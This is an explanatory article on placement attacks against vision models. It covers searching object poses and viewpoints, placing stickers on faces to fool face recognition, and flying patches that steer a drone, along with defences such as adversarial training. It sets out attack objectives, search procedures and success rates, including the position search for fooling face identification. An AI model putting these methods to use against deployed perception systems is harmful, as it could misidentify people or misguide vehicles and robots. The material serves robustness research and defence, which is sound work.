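# Choosing the position and orientation of a physical object to mislead a vision model

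## What a placement attack searches for

A vision model is a computer program that interprets camera images. An image classifier returns one label, such as "school bus". An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and labels each box. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, writes sentences about the scene, and a vision-language-action model turns images and an instruction into robot movements. All of these models make mistakes on some images that people understand easily. An input built to cause such a mistake is called an adversarial example.

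Much of the research on adversarial examples studies pixel perturbations, which are changes made directly to the values of a digital image, usually with a small limit on each pixel. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) write the altered image as x + δ, where x is the clean image, δ is the change, and the size of δ may not exceed a limit ε. In the experiments tabulated in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a typical limit is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about eight of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The attacker has to reach the image after the camera has taken it and before the model reads it.

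Other attacks change the scene that the camera records. The best-known tool is the patch, a printed pattern optimised to mislead a model, which the attacker attaches to a surface. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), gives two early examples of such physically realizable attacks: printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that mislead a classifier of road signs.

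A placement attack searches for a position, an orientation, or both, at which an object makes a vision model fail. The object may be ordinary, such as a fire truck, or it may carry writing or a patch. The search is usually called an attack even when researchers run it to find a model's failures, and even when the same failure could also happen by accident.

### From pose to picture

Six numbers describe a rigid object's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Three give its position along perpendicular axes, and three give its rotation: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forward or back) and roll (leaning to one side). Changing the pose does not change the object's shape, size or colours.

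The camera also has a pose, and a camera view is what the camera records from one position, pointing in one direction. Moving a sign a metre closer to the camera has the same effect on the sign's apparent size as moving the camera a metre closer to the sign, but the background shifts only when the camera moves. The attacker chooses the object's pose, while the camera's pose usually depends on a driver, a pedestrian or a robot.

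To try out thousands of poses, researchers mostly rely on rendering, which computes a picture from a description of a three-dimensional scene. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) describe a renderer as a function that takes the object's shape, its surface colours, the background, the camera and the lighting, and outputs a flat image. They hold these inputs fixed and vary only the six pose numbers, which rotate and then shift every point of the object before the program draws it.

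Why should a model care about pose at all? Part of the answer is simple geometry. OpenCV's *Camera Calibration*, a page of documentation for a widely used computer vision library, gives the standard formula for an idealised camera without lens distortion:

u = f · X / Z + c

Here u is a point's horizontal position in the image, in pixels. X is how far the point lies to the side of the camera's axis, and Z is how far it is in front of the camera. The focal length f, also in pixels, measures how strongly the lens magnifies, and c is the horizontal position of the image centre. The width in the image of a flat object facing the camera is therefore f times its real width, divided by its distance.

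A square sign 0.5 m across, facing a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels, spans 600 × 0.5 / 2 = 150 pixels at 2 m and 75 pixels at 4 m. Turning the sign 60 degrees about its vertical axis at 4 m shrinks its width by the cosine of 60 degrees, which is one half, to about 37 pixels. Its height stays near 75 pixels, with the nearer edge at about 79 and the farther one at about 71. The sign's area falls from 22,500 pixels at 2 m to about 2,800, an eighth as much. A line of ten characters that filled the sign would go from 15 pixels per character to fewer than 4. If the software then halves the image's width and height before the model receives it, these widths halve again, because the focal length in pixels scales with the image.

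So the same printed surface can give the model a lot of information or almost none. *AdvScene* (2026), which tests fixed patches in realistic scenes, concentrates on distance, viewpoint and camera pose because they directly change a patch's pixel resolution and distort its appearance. Pose also determines which side of an object faces the camera, what hides part of it, and whether its orientation was common in the training data. The size formula doesn't account for these effects, which matter more than size for some objects.

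### The objective

The various placement attacks differ in detail, but one general problem covers them:

maximise over Θ ∈ A:  E_v [ L( f( I(Θ, v) ), y ) ] − λ · P(Θ)

Θ (theta) is the object's pose, the six numbers the attacker may choose. The camera view is v, and I(Θ, v) is the image of the object in pose Θ from that view. The model is f, and its output for that image is f(I(Θ, v)). The correct output is y, and L measures the error. In the simplest version, L is 1 if the model fails in the way the attacker wants and 0 otherwise. E_v is the expected value, or average, over the views the attacker considers relevant. In practice, it is an average over a sample of those views. With the simplest version of L, this average is the attack success rate over those views.

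The remaining symbols describe how the attacker keeps the result believable. A is the set of poses that the attacker will consider. P(Θ) is a penalty that grows as the placement becomes less plausible, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much that penalty counts relative to the model's error. Suppose the attacker counts a single view, so that the error is either 0 or 1, and the penalty runs from 0 to 1. If λ is below 1, an absurd placement that fools the model still scores above 0, while a perfectly natural placement that fails to fool it scores at most 0. The penalty can then help the search choose among placements that work, but it can't make the search prefer one that fails.

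An average over views also hides how the successes are distributed. A sign with a 60% success rate may mislead the model for most of a long approach and stop working near the end, or it may work in scattered frames with correct readings in between. The formula treats these cases alike, but the difference matters both for a robot that acts on each frame and for a system that combines several frames before acting.

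Existing attacks often use only part of the formula. Alcorn and colleagues use one fixed virtual camera, so they have nothing to average, and they include no penalty term. In *Extended to Reality*, Li and Chen (2026) place objects bearing text in front of multimodal language models. They keep the penalty but also write their objective for a single frame. Studies of a fixed attack, such as *AdvScene*, drop the maximisation. They leave the object unchanged, vary v, and map the operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions under which the attack still works.

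### Searching the pose, the pattern or both

In the first design, the attacker keeps the pattern fixed and searches for a pose. Alcorn and colleagues leave each object's shape and colours unchanged. Li and Chen choose the words on the object first, then search for a place to put it.

The reverse design fixes the pose, or leaves it to chance, and searches the pattern. A patch on a particular road sign is the simplest case: the sign stands where it stands, and only the print is open to choice. The difficulty is that a pattern tuned to one photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered it with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises an attack for its average effect over many sampled views or distortions:

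maximise over x′:  E_t [ log p( y_target | t(x′) ) ] − λ · E_t [ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

The original pattern is x and the altered one is x′. Each t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen range. It may rotate, shift or darken the pattern, or render a whole object covered with it. The model assigns probability p(y_target | t(x′)) to the attacker's chosen wrong answer after the transformation, and taking the logarithm makes this probability easier to optimise. The function d measures how different the altered and original versions look. For d, Athalye and colleagues use a distance between colours designed to match human perception. At each step, the program draws a few new transformations, calculates how to change each colour in the pattern to raise the average, and makes a small change in that direction. The best-known result is a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle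 in most photographs.

Like the general objective, EOT contains an average over views and a penalty with weight λ. In EOT, the attacker optimises the object's colours, and the object's pose is one of the things that vary within the average. A placement attack that searches only the pose optimises Θ and leaves the colours unchanged. EOT's penalty discourages visible changes to the surface, while the placement attack's penalty discourages strange positions.

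EOT gives no guarantee outside the range of transformations that the attacker samples. For their simulated objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation but varied the camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 in the renderer's units, which by the size formula changes the apparent width by a factor of 1.2. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applies EOT to a camera on a robot's wrist and averages over the distance and two viewing angles. Its starting distances run from 25 to 80 cm, a factor of 3.2. The description "optimised with EOT" is therefore incomplete without the ranges. Athalye and colleagues observe that a larger range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the pattern.

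In the third design, the attacker searches pose and pattern together, maximising over both Θ and x′. This is harder than solving the two problems one after the other, because the best pattern can differ between positions, and a position that works poorly with the first pattern may work well with another.

The choice of design also affects how much the attacker must know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals and use them to calculate how a small change to the input alters the output. NIST's definition is stricter and includes knowledge of the training data. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit an image and see the model's output, which may be a confidence score or just a label.

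With black-box access, searching over pose has a large advantage over searching over pixels because it involves far fewer unknowns. An attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate the effect of each unknown by changing it slightly and querying the model again. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that estimating these effects once for a 200 by 200 pixel colour image, which has 120,000 values, takes 120,001 queries. The same estimate for the six numbers that describe a pose takes seven queries.

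That advantage has limits. Athalye and colleagues note that for any single pose, each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of the colours on the object's surface plus a constant, so the effect of a colour change is easy to calculate. Changing the pose changes the weights and hides parts of the surface. Alcorn and colleagues found that the attacker's objective varies very irregularly with pose and does not improve smoothly towards the best pose. Seven queries give a direction for the next small step, but that step may not bring the attacker closer to a good pose. An attacker who receives only labels is even worse off, because most small movements leave the label unchanged.

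### Keeping the placement plausible

For pixel perturbations, the limit ε both defines what the attacker may do and keeps the change hard to see. No single number does both for placement. Turning a chair on its side changes nearly every pixel the chair occupies by far more than any usual ε, yet a passer-by may think nothing of it. Lifting the chair slightly can look odd, because it may be left hovering in the air. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the looser standard for physical attacks in general as "perceptible but not conspicuous".

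Physical plausibility, the degree to which a placement obeys physics and looks normal in its setting, can enter the search in several ways:

- Fixed rules exclude placements outright, for example any that leave an object without support or make it overlap another.
- Bounded ranges limit each pose number separately, as when Alcorn and colleagues keep the object's centre within the camera's frame.
- Restriction to surfaces lets a sticker or poster slide and turn on a wall, a car door or a face but never leave it.
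- A score from a model rates each candidate placement automatically, and Li and Chen use a multimodal language model for this.
- A score from people records how natural the scene looks to human judges.

Rules, ranges and surfaces limit the allowed set A, often by removing some of the six numbers. A bin that must stand upright on level ground has three left, two for its position and one for the direction it faces. Scores from a model are easy to include in the penalty P. Human ratings could also be included in principle, but a search that tries hundreds of poses would need too many of them, and Li and Chen collect human ratings in a separate evaluation.

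These constraints vary greatly in strength. Alcorn and colleagues keep the object in view but permit every rotation, so a bus may hang upside down in empty space. That is a fair way to test how much of the pose space a classifier gets right, but it gives little evidence about what somebody could leave at a roadside without drawing attention.

Before comparing success rates, we therefore need to know what each attacker searches (the pose, the pattern or both), over which camera views the attacker counts success, and what constraint keeps the placement plausible. The search and the test may use different views, so we need to know the views for each. For example, Li and Chen's objective scores one frame at a time, while their reported success rates cover frames from whole camera trajectories, the sequences of positions and directions from which a moving camera sees the scene.

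## Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

The simplest placement attack changes only the object's pose. In 2018, Alcorn and colleagues measured how often an image classifier recognises everyday objects across their possible poses. They bought about 100 three-dimensional models from online marketplaces and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that the classifier recognised in ordinary poses. Twenty are vehicles, and the others include a traffic light, a park bench and an umbrella. Each belongs to a category in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test classifiers.

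Alcorn and colleagues' main classifier, Google's Inception-v3, labels about 77% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy on the rendered objects was 83% when they stood upright near the camera and were turned only about the vertical axis. The researchers then drew three million random poses per object, a million under each of three lighting settings. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09% of these correctly, hence the often-quoted figure that such networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. Accuracy ranged from 0.3% for a jeep to almost 50% for the umbrella.

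The 97% is a share of all sampled poses, including those so distant that the object covers few pixels. Correct answers clustered close to the camera, so some of the failures probably occurred because the object looked small. In a second experiment, which is more informative about rotation, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that Inception-v3 labelled correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that produced an error was typically 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw. Balls, which look much the same from every side, gave far fewer errors. The error rate was 4% or 5% for three footballs and just under 50% for a volleyball and a ping-pong ball, and the wrong label for those two was often a similar ball.

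### Searching for a chosen mistake

Random sampling is enough to find errors, but an attacker may want a particular wrong label. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took the 50 most common wrong labels and compared three ways of reaching them. Random search, restricted to promising distances, reached the target in 78% of trials. The finite-difference method, which changes each pose number slightly to estimate its effect, reached it in 92%. Each step took 18 renders, two for each of the nine numbers that described the pose. There were nine because the program stored each angle as a sine and a cosine.

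The third method used a renderer that can calculate directly how each pose parameter affects the classifier's output. This should have given the search the best information, but it reached the target in only 32% of trials. The gradients were noisy, and the images differed somewhat from those of the ordinary renderer, so the comparison isn't exact.

Alcorn and colleagues also tried six virtual cameras around the object, hoping that a view from another side would help the search. At each step, the program moved the object according to the camera whose view came closest to the target label. Within 100 steps, this lowered the success rate from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a cat. They tested only those two objects because of the computation required, and they suggest that more steps might reverse the result. The search never averaged over the cameras, so the experiment didn't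 test whether one pose can mislead a model from many directions at once.

The poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence also misled other networks. AlexNet, an older classifier, mislabelled 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 mislabelled 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model works on another, because AlexNet also mislabels 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on other photographs, is better evidence. On 13 objects, it failed for 75.5% of the poses that had misled Inception-v3, compared with 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

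### From one bad pose to a region of them

An attacker who finds one misleading pose in a renderer cannot exactly reproduce its six position and orientation values with a real object and camera, and the real object never looks quite like its digital copy. In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) therefore searched for a probability distribution of viewpoints, most of which should mislead the model. They moved the camera instead of the object, which makes little difference when the object stands alone.

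They also dispensed with hand-made 3D models. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that learns from many images of an object, here 100, to predict the colour and density at every point in space. It can then render the object from viewpoints that no camera has recorded. The search solves:

maximise over p:  E_{v∼p} [ L( f( R(v) ), y ) ] + λ · H(p)

R(v) is the image rendered from viewpoint v, and H(p) = −E[log p(v)] is the entropy of the distribution p, which grows as the viewpoints spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its weight on the single worst viewpoint, because an average can never exceed the maximum.

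The entropy term has a small weight, λ = 0.01. For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, doubling the spread in all six numbers adds 6 × log 2, or about 4.2, to the entropy. The search therefore favours the wider distribution only if the average error falls by less than about 0.04. Here λ is the weight on a reward for spread, whereas in the general objective it is the weight on a penalty for implausible placements. ViewFool has no such penalty and relies on fixed ranges for the six numbers to keep the object recognisable.

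At each of 100 steps, the program draws 50 viewpoints, renders them and moves the distribution towards those with the largest errors. The search needs only black-box access to the classifier's scores. Against ResNet-50, 54% of random viewpoints caused an error, compared with 89% of viewpoints from the searched distribution. Rotation had much more effect than position, with an error rate of 84% when the search varied rotation alone and 55% when it varied position alone.

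Dong and colleagues also tested the viewpoint at the centre of each distribution on the original objects, which in this experiment were themselves 3D models. The entropy term raised the number of successful attacks there from 87 to 91 out of 100 objects for ResNet-50, and from 77 to 88 for ViT-B/16, a classifier with a newer design called a transformer. Inside the NeRF, the term slightly lowered the average success rate over the whole distribution for both models. The attacker therefore trades a little success in simulation for a viewpoint that transfers better to the original object.

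An attacker can also learn from a distribution, but not from a single point, how much error in the camera's position the attack can tolerate. But the search determines the region in which success is counted, so a success rate of 89% there is weak evidence of how many views along the path of a car or robot would fail.

A classifier often fails in several separate regions, but a single Gaussian has only one peak. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced the single Gaussian with a weighted mixture of Gaussians and called the method GMVFool. Against ResNet-50, a mixture of five raised the entropy from −10.14 to −0.69 while the success rate stayed near 91.5%. (The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative, and a higher value still means a wider spread.) Against Swin-B, another transformer, using the mixture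 lowered the success rate from 74% to 70%.

### Training on the bad viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues wanted varied viewpoints mainly for defence. Adversarial training finds inputs that a model gets wrong and trains the model on them. Their version, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), solves a min-max problem:

minimise over W:  Σ_i max over p_i { E_{v∼p_i} [ L( f_W( R_i(v) ), y_i ) ] + λ · H(p_i) }

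W stands for the classifier's adjustable weights, and i runs over the training objects. GMVFool performs the inner maximisation by finding viewpoints from which the classifier does badly on each object. The outer step then adjusts W to reduce the error on a mix of images from those viewpoints and ordinary photographs. Repeating the whole search after every adjustment would take too long, so the program updates the viewpoints for only some objects in each round. It also shares viewpoints between objects of the same category, since the angles that cause errors tend to be similar for, say, two sofas.

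The training set, IM3D, has 1,000 synthetic objects in 100 categories, and Ruan and colleagues held back a tenth of the objects for testing. VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy under GMVFool's attack from 9% to 60% and ViT-B/16's from 29% to 83%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs barely changed. Training on random viewpoints instead gave 34% and 67%. Alcorn and colleagues had earlier tried something similar with AlexNet and only 30 objects. The error rate on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but it was still 89% on new objects from the same categories. VIAT probably did better partly because it used a wider range of training objects.

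The gains on real images are much smaller. On videos of real objects, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by between 0.5 points (shoes) and 5.5 points (cameras). These videos show ordinary views, not the worst ones, so there was sometimes little to gain. For example, the model already recognised 98% of the mugs without VIAT. That doesn't explain the small gain for chairs, where accuracy rose only from 38.8% to 39.8%.

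To compare more models, Ruan and colleagues built ImageNet-V+, a test set of about 100,000 images that GMVFool found by attacking ViT-B/16. The best of 40 classifiers with standard training reached 29% accuracy, while ViT-B/16 reached 75% after VIAT. The comparison favours the retrained model because ImageNet-V+ shows the 1,000 objects of IM3D, most of which were also used to train that model. The 83% accuracy on held-back objects is therefore better evidence.

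Both tests measure resistance to attacks that somebody has already found. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, an extended version of the paper, add a certified radius: a distance around a starting viewpoint within which no change can alter the label. They build a smoothed classifier, which averages the original classifier's output over random disturbances of the viewpoint, and calculate:

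radius = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here σ is the size of the disturbances, p_A is the averaged probability of the top label, and p_B is the averaged probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 0.13. The radius is in units of the rescaled pose numbers, and a radius of 0.1 allows the three angles to change by up to about 18, 7 and 3 degrees, though not all at once.

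VIAT raised the average radius from 0.105 to 0.150 for ResNet-50 and from 0.184 to 0.193 for Swin-B. The guarantee is statistical, based on 1,000 samples per object, and it covers the smoothed classifier applied to NeRF renderings. A car has one camera image of an object it has never scanned, so it can't render the neighbouring viewpoints that the smoothed classifier averages over. The radius can therefore be used to compare models in the laboratory, but it gives no protection on the road.

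### AdvDreamer: new poses from one photograph

ViewFool and GMVFool need many images of each object. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024; ICCV 2025) starts from a single photograph and tests models that connect images with language.

The program first cuts the main object out of the photograph and fills the hole with a plausible background. A second model estimates the object's three-dimensional shape from the one visible side, so the program can rotate it, shift it, and resize it to simulate a change in distance. An image generator then puts the object back into the scene and adds shadows and overlaps. The ranges for these changes are narrower than in the 2018 experiments. One angle can take any value, while the other two stay within 20 and 10 degrees of their starting values, and the size can vary from half to one and a half times the original.

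The loss uses the two encoders found in many of these models, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into lists of numbers. For each label j, the program measures the similarity s_j between the new image and the phrase "a photo of a" followed by the label. With y as the correct label, the loss is:

L = −log [ exp(s_y) / Σ_j exp(s_j) ]

The loss rises as the image matches its correct label less closely relative to the alternatives. It depends only on the encoders, so the same loss works for classification, captioning and question answering.

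A search with this loss alone tends to produce distorted or hovering objects, which mislead the model for the wrong reason. Ruan and colleagues therefore trained a naturalness reward model on at least 100,000 generated images. GPT-4o, OpenAI's multimodal language model, scored each image for visual realism and physical plausibility, and volunteers corrected the scores. The published formula puts a minus sign in front of these scores, which would steer the search towards unnatural images. The minus sign is probably a mistake, since the images became more natural.

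In each round, the search draws a batch of poses and selects the ten that mislead the model most. It keeps the five most natural of those and centres the next round on them. A pose outside the ten therefore has no influence on the search, however natural it is.

The table gives accuracy in percent for two models that match images to labels and two that answer questions about images. "Searched region" is the average accuracy over poses drawn from the final distribution, and "centre" is the accuracy at the pose in the middle of that distribution.

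| Model and task | Original photograph | Random pose | Searched region | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, labels | 98.0 | 62.6 | 54.0 | 18.0 |
| BLIP-2 ViT-G/14, labels | 81.0 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 15.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B), questions | 68.6 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o, questions | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |

For the label-matching models, the search makes a large difference at the centre of the distribution. For GPT-4o, random poses account for 19 of the 25 points lost. This may be partly because Ruan and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o's encoder and searched on a public one instead, but LLaVA-1.5 shows the same pattern even though they used its own encoder. The loss from random poses also includes any damage from rebuilding the object and repainting the scene. A better baseline would be an object rebuilt and returned to its original pose.

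The physical test partly addresses this worry. Ruan and colleagues used 12 real objects to reproduce the poses found by the search, and recorded 3,807 video frames. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 100% on the objects in natural poses, 0% on the generated images and 51% on the video frames, so about half of the drop in accuracy occurred without any image generation. Results varied widely by object. The supplement to *AdvDreamer Unveils* (2025) reports that OpenCLIP recognised the shoe in every frame and the laptop in 99.5%, but the fire truck in 1% and the water jug in none.

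Ruan and colleagues also assembled MM3DTBench, a set of 215 difficult images, some generated and some photographed. They tested 13 multimodal language models on naming the object in each image, once by choosing from four options and once without options. GPT-4o scored highest, with 69% when given options and 47% without. CogVLM, an open model, scored 60% and 40%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 scored 36% and 24%. One model scored just below the 25% expected from guessing among the options. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores don't describe current systems. The scores also don't isolate the effect of pose, because the test set contains only hard cases and wrong options chosen to be easily confused with the right one.

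### Rare data or an attack?

An obvious objection to all of this work is that the failures seem to be gaps in the training data rather than attacks. Photographers usually take pictures of buses standing on their wheels, and a classifier trained on those pictures fails on a bus lying on its roof.

Much of the evidence supports the view that models misclassify familiar objects in unusual poses because their training images lack those poses. Alcorn and colleagues took a selection of misclassified poses, looked through the roughly 1,300 ImageNet photographs of the same category for the most similar images, and found none that resembled them. Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT) helps because it supplies the missing views. In the 2018 experiments, nearly every random pose produced an error, so no search was needed to find one.

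But rarity doesn't fully explain the later results, because some views mislead a model much more often than others, and a search can find them. Random viewpoints misled ResNet-50 about half the time, while the viewpoints ViewFool found misled it nine times in ten. Training ResNet-50 on random views also closed only about half as much of the gap as VIAT did, though it should have closed most of it if unfamiliarity in general were the whole problem.

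The same image can be both rare data, which explains why the model fails, and an attack, which describes how the pose came about. An ordinary accuracy figure weights each pose by how often it appears in the test photographs, so a pose that almost never occurs hardly affects it. That weighting is reasonable for accidents, but a high accuracy figure doesn't show that the model is safe from someone who can put the object in that pose on purpose. The question is then whether they could do so without anyone noticing. The same reasoning applies to Eva-VLA, which searches rotations of objects that robots handle.

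The results with the naturalness reward settle only part of that question. Most of the damage doesn't depend on visibly broken images. OpenCLIP's accuracy over the searched region was 54.0% with the reward and 48.6% without it, while the physical plausibility score rose from 1.39 without the reward to 2.57 with it, on a 0-to-4 scale. However, GPT-4o gave the plausibility scores and had also supplied the first version of the reward model's training data. On 175 test images, the reward model came within one point of human raters 68% of the time. Two uniformly random scores on a five-point scale would be that close 52% of the time.

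The scoring instructions cover blur, odd colours, floating objects and inconsistent shadows, but not whether an object would normally be in that pose in that place. A fire truck on its side in the middle of a street could earn full marks for plausibility, even though passers-by would find it unusual enough to stop and look.

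## Stickers and patches confined to a surface

A sticker on a car or a poster on a wall usually doesn't attract attention, unlike a fire truck on its side. Attaching a flat object to a surface also means the attacker chooses only three pose numbers instead of six, two for its position on the surface and one for its angle. The object can't float or intersect another object, so the search doesn't need a penalty for either.

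### An ordinary sticker on a face

Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, attacked face recognition under this restriction. They took ordinary decorative stickers, left the patterns unchanged, and searched for a position and angle that would make a model name the wrong person. They had black-box access and saw the model's probabilities. The models they attacked, FaceNet, SphereFace and CosFace, date from 2015 to 2018, so the success rates are not estimates for current systems.

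The formula for the attacked image is:

x_adv = (1 − A) ⊙ x + A ⊙ s

Here x is the photograph of the face and s is the image of the sticker. The mask A is 1 at the pixels the sticker covers and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Most patch attacks optimise s with A fixed, but Wei and colleagues move A and leave the sticker's image unchanged. A second mask marks where the sticker may go, which includes the cheeks and forehead but not the eyes or mouth. This restriction keeps the face looking fairly natural and avoids interfering with liveness detection, which often relies on blinking or mouth movements to check that the camera sees a living person and not a photograph.

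A flat sticker pasted into a photograph would look different from a real one on a cheek. The program therefore estimates the face's three-dimensional shape and approximates the surface under the sticker by a parabola, z = a(x − c)² + b, where x runs across the face and z is depth. Paper bends but doesn't stretch, so the length along the curve must equal the sticker's real width w:

∫₀^{w_n} √(1 + 4a²(x − c)²) dx = w

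Solving for w_n gives the width of the bent sticker as seen from the front. If the sticker sits in the middle of the curve and its edges slope away at 45 degrees, it looks about 13% narrower than it is. The program then tilts the sticker to follow the slope of the face from top to bottom. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) used the same two steps earlier for a printed pattern on a hat.

### Searching near the places that work

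Before designing the search, Wei and colleagues tried one sticker at every permitted position on 1,000 faces from each of two public collections. Among the faces on which some position worked, the working positions formed clusters on 96.5% in one collection and 97.8% in the other. Most of these faces had just one cluster. The neighbours of a good position are therefore worth trying, and the search makes use of this:

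1. Draw 120 placements at random, each consisting of a permitted position and an angle.
2. Query the model with each placement and rank them by the probability the model gives to the right person. Lower is better.
3. For each of the best placements, try eight neighbouring positions and take the best neighbour as a candidate.
4. For the others, build a candidate from the best placement and two random ones: best + 0.5 × (random₁ − random₂).
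5. Compare each candidate with the placement it would replace and keep the better one.
6. Repeat from step 2 for up to 30 rounds, stopping as soon as the model names the wrong person.

This is a form of differential evolution, named after the difference in step 4. Following a gradient would be difficult here because the permitted area has holes at the eyes and mouth, and a small move can land in one. Eva-VLA also uses an evolutionary search, for objects on a robot's table.

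The ranking rule changes during the search. Once the most likely wrong person comes close to the right one, the program ranks placements by:

J = p_true − p_rival + 20 · (1 − p_rival / p_true)

Lower values of J are again better. The attack succeeds only when the model gives one wrong person a higher probability than the right one, so concentrating probability on a single wrong person is more efficient than spreading it over many.

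The table gives the results for one sticker on FaceNet.

| Search | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary differential evolution | 29% | 1,107 |
| With the changing ranking rule | 42% | 764 |
| With the neighbour search | 55% | 871 |
| With both | 76% | 478 |
| Every permitted position at 30 angles | 80% | 11,640 |

The full method finds a working placement on nearly every face that has one, using about 4% of the queries an exhaustive search needs. Few of these successes are due to luck. The ordinary version also starts from 120 random placements, so 120 random guesses alone would have worked on at most about 29% of faces. On a fifth of the faces, no placement worked, and the attacker would need a different sticker.

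The same sticker succeeded on 64% of faces against SphereFace and 70% against CosFace. Making a model name a chosen person was harder, with a best success rate of 51%, even though the chosen person was always the one the model ranked second. Wei and colleagues also tested a commercial service that searches a database for the closest face. It returned the wrong person for 39% to 46% of faces, depending on the sticker and the collection.

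### The sticker on real faces

For the physical test, nine people wore stickers at the computed positions and turned their heads in front of a camera. FaceNet misidentified the wearer in 97% of frames on average, and the rate was at least 82% for every person and model. When the search did not account for the sticker bending, FaceNet's average was 54%.

The 97% can't be compared directly with the 76% for photographs, because it is a percentage of frames and the nine people were a selected group. It is still surprisingly high for a search that considered only a single view and didn't use EOT. The clusters probably help, since a sticker slightly out of place is usually still inside a working region. A ready-made sticker also avoids the colour errors that come from printing an optimised pattern.

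Wei and colleagues argue that the attack looks natural because people often wear stickers, but they collected no human ratings. A sticker between the eyebrows is physically possible and might go unnoticed at a football match, but it would look odd at a passport gate.

They also tried adversarial training as a defence. Training FaceNet on images of the attacker's own sticker lowered the success rate by 16 points, while training on a different sticker lowered it by only 2. The training apparently made the model more robust to a particular pattern rather than to stickers in vulnerable places.

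In *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023) searched for a distribution of patch positions and angles, using the same kind of entropy reward as ViewFool. They found that the regions of a given face where a patch works partly overlap between models. An attacker can therefore learn these regions on one model and start from them when attacking another. A defender can use the same distribution to generate varied placements for training.

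### Optimising the pattern as well

If no position works for a given sticker, the attacker can change the pattern too. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* that the choices of pattern and position depend on each other. A pattern optimised over or beside a facial feature, such as an eyebrow or an eye, tends to resemble that feature and works well only near that position.

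They compared several attacks on the database-matching task, averaging over three models and both goals (matching any wrong person or a chosen one). The 2021 sticker search, which changes only the position, succeeded in 39% of cases. Two attacks that change only the pattern succeeded in 42% and 47%, and optimising position and pattern together raised the rate to 66%.

Most of that gain comes from changing both the pattern and the position, rather than from changing them simultaneously. An older method that prepares a set of textures and then searches for a texture and a position reached 62%, but it needed more than a thousand queries on average, while the simultaneous method needed between 11 and 77. The simultaneous method saves queries largely by computing its patterns on other face models, to which the attacker has full access.

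*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023) removes the surface restriction. The target is a small drone that follows a person, steering by the position that a network called PULP-Frontnet estimates from each camera image. A second drone carries printed patches into view to make the network report a position chosen by the attacker.

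Their method optimises the patch's location by gradient, so the program must be able to calculate how a tiny shift changes the image. It does this with a differentiable placement function:

C′ = place(C, P, T)

C is the camera image, P is the patch, and T contains a scale and a horizontal and vertical shift. For each pixel of the new image, a function of this kind works out which point of the patch belongs there. If the point falls between patch pixels, the function blends the nearest ones. In one dimension, a point at 3.3 gets 0.7 times the brightness of pixel 3 plus 0.3 times that of pixel 4. Moving the point slightly to the right changes the result at a rate equal to the difference between the two brightnesses. The program can follow this change through the network to the final error and adjust the patch and its location together:

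minimise over P, T:  E_C [ ‖ p_target − f( place(C, P, T) ) ‖ ]

Here f is the network, p_target is the position the attacker wants it to output, and the average is over many camera images. With several patches and targets, the program also learns which patch suits which target.

T describes a place in the image, and the camera's calibration converts it into a pose for the attacking drone. The scale determines how far away the drone must fly. T contains no rotation because an ordinary drone can't hold a chosen roll angle while it hovers.

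On the compressed version of the network that runs on the drone, patches optimised for fixed random locations had a mean error of 0.162. Optimising the patch and its location jointly reduced this to 0.046. Since a joint search can get stuck at a poor location, Hanfeld and colleagues also tested a hybrid that adds random restarts. The hybrid's error was 14% lower than the joint method's on the uncompressed network but slightly higher on the compressed one. It also took about ten times as long, and they prefer the joint method.

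The real flights are weaker evidence. The attacker tried to pull the victim along a chosen path. The victim's mean distance from that path was 0.57 m when it followed a person with no attacker present, and 0.47 m with only the attacker present. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.25 m. With both present, the distance fell to 0.34 m, but the person's own movements caused part of that drop.

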